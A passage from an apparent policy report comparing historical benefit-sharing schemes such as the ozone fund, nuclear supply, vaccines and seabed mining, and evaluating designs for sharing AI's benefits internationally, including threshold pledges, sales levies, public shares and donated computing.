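In this invented example, the chips and weights lose their value over three years as better ones appear. A government that looks only one year ahead leaves with them, while one that plans for three years stays, because staying is worth $210 million and leaving $120 million. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so in this respect AI is safer to share. But a country that wanted a weapon might need the model for only a few months.

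Suppliers can reduce the risk by sharing what they can withdraw. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations old, limiting their speed, or providing computing power that can run existing models but not train new ones. Nuclear suppliers similarly prefer selling reactor fuel to selling enrichment plants. Separating what is safe to share from what is dangerous is harder for AI, which, as O'Keefe notes, has far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Some governments would also regard rented, slowed-down models as a poor reward for accepting inspections.

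### When a condition becomes coercion

Recipients have good reason to fear that suppliers will change the terms later. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1978 Congress required buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do. After years of dispute, France took over the supply in 1982. The American concern was reasonable after India's 1974 nuclear test, but India had built the power station relying on the earlier promise.

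One way to judge a condition is by what happens to a country that refuses it. A country that only goes without a subsidy is no worse off, but if it also loses chips and export markets it would otherwise have had, the offer is closer to a threat. *Chips for Peace* combines both approaches, with members sharing benefits and blocking exports to outsiders. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose would also hurt outsiders, including countries that had no part in writing the standards.

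Supporters can reply that some pressure is justified if careless AI development endangers everyone, and that the ozone treaty also restricted trade with non-members. But that treaty also gave developing countries an equal say. O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members design the benefits, and Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier AI on the governing board. The coercion objection is strong if recipients have no such say in decisions.

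It also matters whether powerful states accept the same rules as others. IAEA inspections under the NPT verify the promises of countries without nuclear weapons, but not those of the five nuclear-weapon states. The AI plans could be fairer, since American and Chinese companies would have to meet the standards too. But Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, so the strongest states would still be exempt in the area that matters most to them.

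Suppliers struggle to impose conditions when a rival asks for none. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology despite American objections. China's WAICO appears to require no inspections. Supplier states could promise not to undercut each other, as members of export control groups do, but that would require an agreement between the United States and China. It would also deprive buyers of the bargaining power they get from competition.

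### Why would the leader pay?

A country that is far ahead may decide that it can protect itself with export controls and a strong army, and that it owes other countries nothing. Whether it should buy their consent depends on how much danger that removes. If sharing costs the United States $5 billion a year, and an AI disaster that began abroad would cost it $1 trillion, sharing is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure that reduction, so an official who doubts the danger will refuse to pay. One who accepts it may still hope that Europe or Japan will pay instead.

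The best reason for a leader to share is that leads don't last. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, and American chip controls already depend on Japan and the Netherlands. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that a leader could offer others benefits to stay out of the race and use the extra time for safety work. A country far behind might accept benefits alone, but China might fear that the United States would keep the technology after China had stopped its own work. The Baruch Plan failed over the same question of which side had to act first.

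Recent American proposals put more weight on influence than on common safety rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips to make deals with countries that both powers are courting, and warned that American companies would lose foreign markets if controls were too strict. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they would have less reason to want frontier computing of their own. The CNAS approach resembles the logic of Atoms for Peace, and it gives the United States a reason to pay for sharing. It also keeps recipients dependent and places no new limits on American developers.

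*International Agreements on AI Safety* goes further and proposes a treaty that would let a network of government safety institutes pause dangerous development. Under this proposal, countries would join mainly because they fear the risks, and shared benefits would be an added incentive for those behind the frontier. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, and its supporters concede that governments may act only after AI has done serious harm. Governments finished negotiating the NPT in 1968, six years after the Cuban missile crisis.

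## What the cases have in common, and which designs answer the obstacles

Here are the nine cases, sorted by the five questions. Where one case contains two schemes with different results, the row covers both.

| Case | Who would pay | When | What the payer gets back | What the payer fears | Who can enforce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Shareholders of a very rich AI company | In years of extreme profit | Goodwill, perhaps a safer race | Losing investors to rivals | The distributor, in court | No known signatory |
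| OpenAI's profit cap | Investors | After they reach their caps | A place in the company | Missing the largest returns | The nonprofit's board, state attorneys general | Removed in 2025; the foundation got 26% |
| UN fund for AI | Governments, philanthropies, perhaps platforms | Now | A share of a general benefit | Paying while others don't | Nobody | No known pledge |
| Direct US and Chinese sharing | Companies and taxpayers | Deal by deal | Customers, allies, influence | Helping the rival | The supplier, by cutting off supply | Real but selective, and mostly sales |
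| Deep-sea mining | Mining companies and their governments | Loans at the start, royalties later | A secure title to mine | Losing control and technology; setting a precedent | The Authority and a tribunal, over members only | No mining revenue; terms rewritten in 1994 |
| Vaccines and virus samples | Rich governments, manufacturers | COVID-19: in the emergency. Flu: yearly | COVID-19: insurance. Flu: virus samples | Going short at home | COVID-19: nobody. Flu: WHO, by contract | COVAX delivered late; flu companies pay, though no pandemic has tested their promised doses |
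| Seeds and genetic data | Companies that sell products | Seeds: after a sale. Data: yearly | Seeds: samples. Data: almost nothing | Costs that rivals escape; setting a precedent | Seeds: a contract. Data: nobody | Very little from companies |
| Ozone and climate | Rich governments | Ozone: every three years. Climate: yearly | Ozone: fewer cancers, new sales. Climate: a benefit spread worldwide | An open-ended bill | Ozone: trade limits on outsiders. Climate: nobody | Ozone: most money paid. Climate: two years late, mostly loans |
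| Nuclear technology | Supplier states | Yearly, and deal by deal | Promises not to build bombs; reactor sales | Spreading the bomb | Inspectors; suppliers, by withholding fuel | Modest, steady aid; some recipients cheated |

### What goes with payment

The ozone fund and the influenza framework have collected money most dependably. Both have five features that the UN's AI fund mostly lacks:

- **The payer gets something back itself.** American chemical companies sold the substitutes for CFCs, and vaccine makers receive the viruses they need.
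- **Recipients can withhold something.** India and China could have filled the world with CFC refrigerators, and Indonesia could keep its bird flu samples.
- **Staying out costs something.** A country outside the ozone treaty loses trade, and a company outside the flu network loses its supply of viruses.
- **The bill has a limit.** The ozone fund pays only the extra cost of complying, and flu companies pay half the cost of running a known set of laboratories.
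- **Each payer has an assigned share.** A minister or finance director can't offer a token amount and call it generous.

Giving donors a return and having something to withhold from them probably matter most, because both give donors a reason to want the scheme. Assigning each donor a share of the cost helps only once donors have decided to pay. The 1982 seabed treaty assigned each government a share of the first mine's cost, and the governments that would have paid most refused to join.

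Schemes stall differently depending on when payment is due. If it is due now and voluntary, as with the UN's AI fund or the Cali Fund, payers wait for each other to pay. If it is due only after someone becomes rich, signing is easier, but the future payers have years to change the terms. OpenAI's cap and the seabed royalties both disappeared or shrank before producing any money.

### The cases that do not fit

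Some schemes have paid out money without most of these features. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has spent more than $65 billion, although its donors choose their own contributions and its recipients have little to withhold. Public alarm about an epidemic can evidently sustain contributions without a formula, at least for a while, though pledges have since fallen short.

Asking for a limited amount doesn't guarantee payment either. The Adaptation Fund asked for $300 million in 2026 and received a sixth of it. The plant treaty has a binding contract, but companies avoid it by using material it doesn't cover.

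Companies that give away open-weight models fit the list worst. Nobody assigned Meta or Moonshot a share, and the recipients had nothing to withhold. This kind of sharing can be very large, but it continues only while it suits the company.

### What countries outside the frontier can withhold

Countries that don't build frontier AI supply things the industry needs, but few of those things are as hard to replace as Indonesia's virus samples were. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves the global South's bargaining power as a question for further research.

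#### Customers

A government that hosts no frontier developer can set conditions for selling a model in its market, though it cannot regulate the model while a company is building it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats this kind of leverage as part of what makes a country an AI "middle power". The largest and fastest-growing groups of users are now in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, according to ORF Middle East, a branch of an Indian think tank. At the Barbados summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before gaining access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, dpa-AFX reported.

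Whether the threat works depends on the size of the market. Suppose a company earns $10 a year from each user. A country with 2 million users can threaten $20 million of its revenue, so the company will refuse a condition that costs $50 million. A bloc with 100 million users can threaten $1 billion, and the company will probably accept. Users who pay nothing give their government much less power, though a company that hopes to charge them later may still not want to lose them.

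#### Parts, minerals and power

Countries that are already rich have the strongest positions. Brookings (2026) found that almost no country can control every layer of AI, because different countries hold the choke points. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, according to Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026). Chatham House advises middle powers with industrial strengths to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

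Using such a position as a threat is risky. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that Washington could retaliate through chip licences, cloud contracts or security ties, and recommends treating mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. If the Dutch government did threaten to withhold lithography machines, it would also be more likely to ask for access for Dutch companies than for computers in Malawi.

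Some poorer countries have minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it market power. Prices more than doubled in 2025 after it halted exports, but the halt affected battery makers far more than AI companies, and Congo lost export income while it lasted.

A country with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres in return for access to models. The country's bargaining position improves after construction, because the foreign company cannot move the building or the power line. But the country still depends on the company for new chips.

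#### Data and people

Text already on the web resembles the published gene sequences behind the Cali Fund, because AI companies can copy it without asking. Data from inside a factory or a hospital is more like a virus sample, because its holder can withhold it. Brookings describes how Japanese companies could train shared models for robots without letting the raw data leave the plant. A ministry of health with good records in a language that few models handle well could bargain in the same way, if patients consent and it bargains before handing over the records.

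Talent is hard for a country to withhold. A Nigerian engineer can take a job in London, and her government could stop her only by restricting her freedom.

#### Cooperation on safety

The United States needs foreign customs officers to catch smuggled chips, so a trading hub can offer useful help by inspecting cargo and reporting resales. Refusing to cooperate is less attractive to a country that would share the danger, as Indonesia would have.

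*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious way to give lagging states bargaining power. Chips would contain devices that enforce agreed rules, and lagging states would get a veto over some uses. These states would rarely use the veto, but could trade it for a slowdown or for shared technology. The leading states would first have to agree to install the devices, so the idea could help more with protecting a deal than with reaching one.

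#### Two suppliers or one

Competition between the United States and China gives buyers some bargaining power even if they have no minerals or machines to offer, but Washington has considered limiting that power. Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain, with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar members from also joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Brookings thinks the immediate target was China's WAICO, since Kazakhstan had joined both groups. Whether the letter was sent is unclear.

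According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the United States has a short and probably shrinking period in which it can shape how AI spreads, which is another reason for buyers to bargain early.

### Five designs for AI

None of the five designs below has every feature of the ozone fund, but they have different weaknesses, so some of them could work together.

| Design | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacle it leaves | Likeliest opponents |
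|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges that bind once enough rivals sign | Losing investors to a company that hasn't pledged | Making the winner pay | A company far ahead |
| A small assessed levy | Free riding among members | A weak reason to join | The United States, AI companies |
| Public shares in AI companies | Relying on a company's later generosity | Slow income, and a purchase price | Founders, finance ministers |
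| Computing or access in kind | Little private return for the giver | Dependence on the giver | Security officials, companies short of chips |
| A start by a small group | Waiting for every country to agree | Free riding by outsiders | Washington, countries left out |

#### Pledges that bind once enough rivals sign

The five donors from the opening example can choose how many signatures their agreement needs. Each pays $10 billion, and every payment is worth $4 billion to each of the five. If the agreement binds only those who sign, the results are:

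| Signatures needed | Net gain for each signatory | Net gain for each outsider | Average across all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 4 | $6 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | – | $10 billion |

Donors who choose the threshold before they know who will sign should require all five to sign. If they require only three, each donor hopes to be one of the two who stay out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, model this choice as a game in which countries agree on a threshold and then decide whether to join. They find that countries do choose a threshold that limits their own freedom to stay out, although some may still not join.

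Resentment can ruin an agreement that leaves some parties out. With the earlier formula for relative gains, a signatory at the threshold of three values the deal at 2 − 10k, where k measures how much it minds being behind. If k is above 0.2, it prefers no deal. In laboratory experiments too, groups that voted on their own threshold cooperated well when the best result needed every player, but when it needed only some, players often deliberately blocked agreements that would have earned them money.

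A high ratification threshold gives the last country needed to meet it a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

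For a Windfall Clause, the threshold should cover companies that raise money from the same investors, since losing those investors is the main drawback of signing first. That would leave out most Chinese companies, which helps because American shareholders would doubt that a Chinese court would enforce the pledge. The threshold should also be set as a share of the market, since a list of names would miss new companies.

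A company with a large lead would still resist, as in Bova and colleagues' model. Because of competition law, governments would probably have to invite the pledge. A threshold also does not make the winner pay, although a dozen losing companies with signed contracts would be harder to ignore than a single charity.

#### A small assessed levy

Suppose governments paid $1 billion a year into the UN's AI fund and split the cost by the UN's budget scale, under which the United States pays 22% and China 20%. The columns show what happens if these two largest payers refuse and the others make up the difference.

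| Country | Everyone pays | Without the United States | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $220 million | – | – |
| China | $200 million | $256 million | – |
| Japan | $69 million | $89 million | $119 million |
| Germany | $57 million | $73 million | $98 million |
| Britain | $40 million | $51 million | $69 million |

All of them can afford these sums. But Germany's share rises by 70% if both frontier states stay out, and German voters would ask why they were paying for the two countries that earn most from AI. China would object to being a donor at all, since it has kept its status as a developing country in the ozone and climate treaties.

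Governments could instead charge AI companies a percentage of their sales in each participating country. If AI sales in 30 countries totaled $100 billion a year, a 0.5% charge would raise $500 million a year. As with the market-wide charge suggested for the Cali Fund, competitors would pay the same rate, and a company that refused to pay would lose its customers in those countries. Of the designs, this one comes closest to the ozone treaty's penalty for staying out.

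The American government would be the main opponent. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies, a day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A large bloc could resist that pressure better than Canada. Spending part of the money on orders from the companies would also help. The ozone fund does this when a donor arranges projects with its own firms.

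Even with a levy, the members would still have to agree on who receives the money, which Dennis and colleagues also leave open. The 92 most vulnerable states have roughly 1.4 billion people. Splitting $1 billion equally between the states would give about $1,000 to each person in Tuvalu and 8 cents to each person in Ethiopia. Splitting it by population would give Tuvalu about $7,000 in total, less than the price of one advanced chip.

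#### Public shares in AI companies

The AI Growth Bond, the jointly owned fund of AI shares that Dennis and colleagues describe, would pay out very little at first. Suppose the fund buys $1 billion of shares, which is 0.1% of a company worth $1 trillion, and sells 4% of its holding each year because the company pays no dividend. The sales would raise $40 million in the first year, or about $435,000 for each of the 92 states. If the shares rose twentyfold, the yearly sum would be $800 million.

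Shares therefore suit the future problems of lost wages and extreme profits, but they do little for a country that needs electricity and engineers now. Governments may also prefer to own shares themselves rather than through a joint fund, as the United States did in August 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. A joint fund would probably have to let contributors keep part of the gains.

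Founders would worry about foreign governments voting at shareholder meetings, but non-voting shares would solve that. Conflicts of interest within the governments would be harder to solve, because a finance ministry that owns part of an AI company loses money when the country's regulator delays the company's next model.

#### Computing or access in kind

Companies would resist this design least when they have spare computing power, because free credits can create customers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue that giving technology is sometimes better than giving money. Mobile phones helped people in poor countries trade and get information without the conditions that often come with aid.

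Donated computing needs careful accounting, as climate loans did. A cloud company with idle chips might give away credits with a list price of $100 million that cost it $30 million to provide. If donors could choose their own figure, it would report $100 million. When chips are scarce, each free hour displaces a paying customer, so the true cost is close to the full price, and companies would give far less.

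Access can also stop suddenly. In June 2026 an American export order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls. A clinic in Ghana that depended on those models would have lost access because of a decision Ghana had no part in.

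Shared machines in the recipients' own region would be safer, because a supplier could still refuse to replace old chips but couldn't switch off the existing ones from abroad unless someone had built that control into them. *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in October, a month before the Barbados summit proposed regional pools, Nigeria suggested that African countries combine their computing so that researchers could do work that no single country could support. Donors could also give vouchers that a country may spend with any provider, though companies would like these less, since the money might go to a competitor.

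#### A start by a small group

Several successful schemes began small. Gavi started with $750 million from the Gates Foundation, and five countries (Brazil, Britain, Chile, France and Norway) founded Unitaid in 2006. The founders of both went ahead without waiting for the General Assembly. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several overlapping bodies will govern AI, including narrow coalitions that can move faster than universal ones. It warns that these bodies may duplicate or undercut each other.

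The reason to start small is that a small group can adopt a formula without the consent of countries that oppose any formula. Lack of attention is no longer a reason, since the Center on International Cooperation counted 128 speeches that mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

Middle powers are the obvious founders, but they have expensive plans of their own. According to Reed's summary of an interview with the analyst Anton Leicht, an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. Brookings puts the cost of a joint effort in industrial AI at several hundred billion dollars. Such a club might share AI among Europe, Japan and South Korea and give nothing to poorer countries.

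Including others need not cost the founders much. One per cent of the EU's planned €200 billion of AI investment would be about $2.3 billion, within the range Guterres set for his fund. If the founders agreed on such a percentage at the start, the amount going to the poorest countries would grow with the founders' own programme. In return, the founders could ask recipients to use common technical standards, which would give the founders' companies a larger market. The founders would still have to put up with free riders and American suspicion of any group outside Pax Silica.

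Of the five designs, a sales levy adopted by a small group with many customers seems the most promising. It would start only when enough members had joined. It has assigned shares, a limited bill and a penalty for companies that refuse. Spending the money on regional computing pools would reduce the dependence that comes with free credits. The group would need the EU, because few others have a market that AI companies could not give up.

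### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nine cases are too few to establish which conditions cause payment. Five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The ozone fund has all five, so it is impossible to tell how it would have done with only three.

The choice of cases also affects the result, because these schemes are well known, and schemes become well known when they succeed impressively or fail after a long argument. A list that included less famous arrangements might make sharing look easier. Under the Universal Postal Union, postal services in poorer countries long paid reduced rates to have their mail delivered abroad, and few people noticed. Several outcomes have other possible explanations. Low metal prices, for example, probably did more than the treaty to prevent seabed mining.

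AI differs from each precedent, partly because it changes so quickly. Governments negotiated over the seabed for more than a decade and then took another 12 years to fix the agreement, while the best AI model is often surpassed within months. A fund that takes five years to design might buy computers for a kind of AI that nobody uses any more. Rapid change also makes early agreements more valuable, since the current leader may soon lose its lead.

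Private companies own AI technology, whereas Eisenhower's government controlled the uranium he offered in 1953. The June 2026 export order suggests this difference is smaller than it looks, because Washington changed who could use a private company's models in a single decision. But a government can more easily forbid a company to share than make it share on good terms.

The danger from AI is harder to compare with the dangers in earlier cases. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments see the risk of AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, which led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly and intrusive. Governments have not yet acted as though they believe this about AI. If they did, they might pay much more for other countries' cooperation, and the ozone and seed funds would be poor guides to how much.
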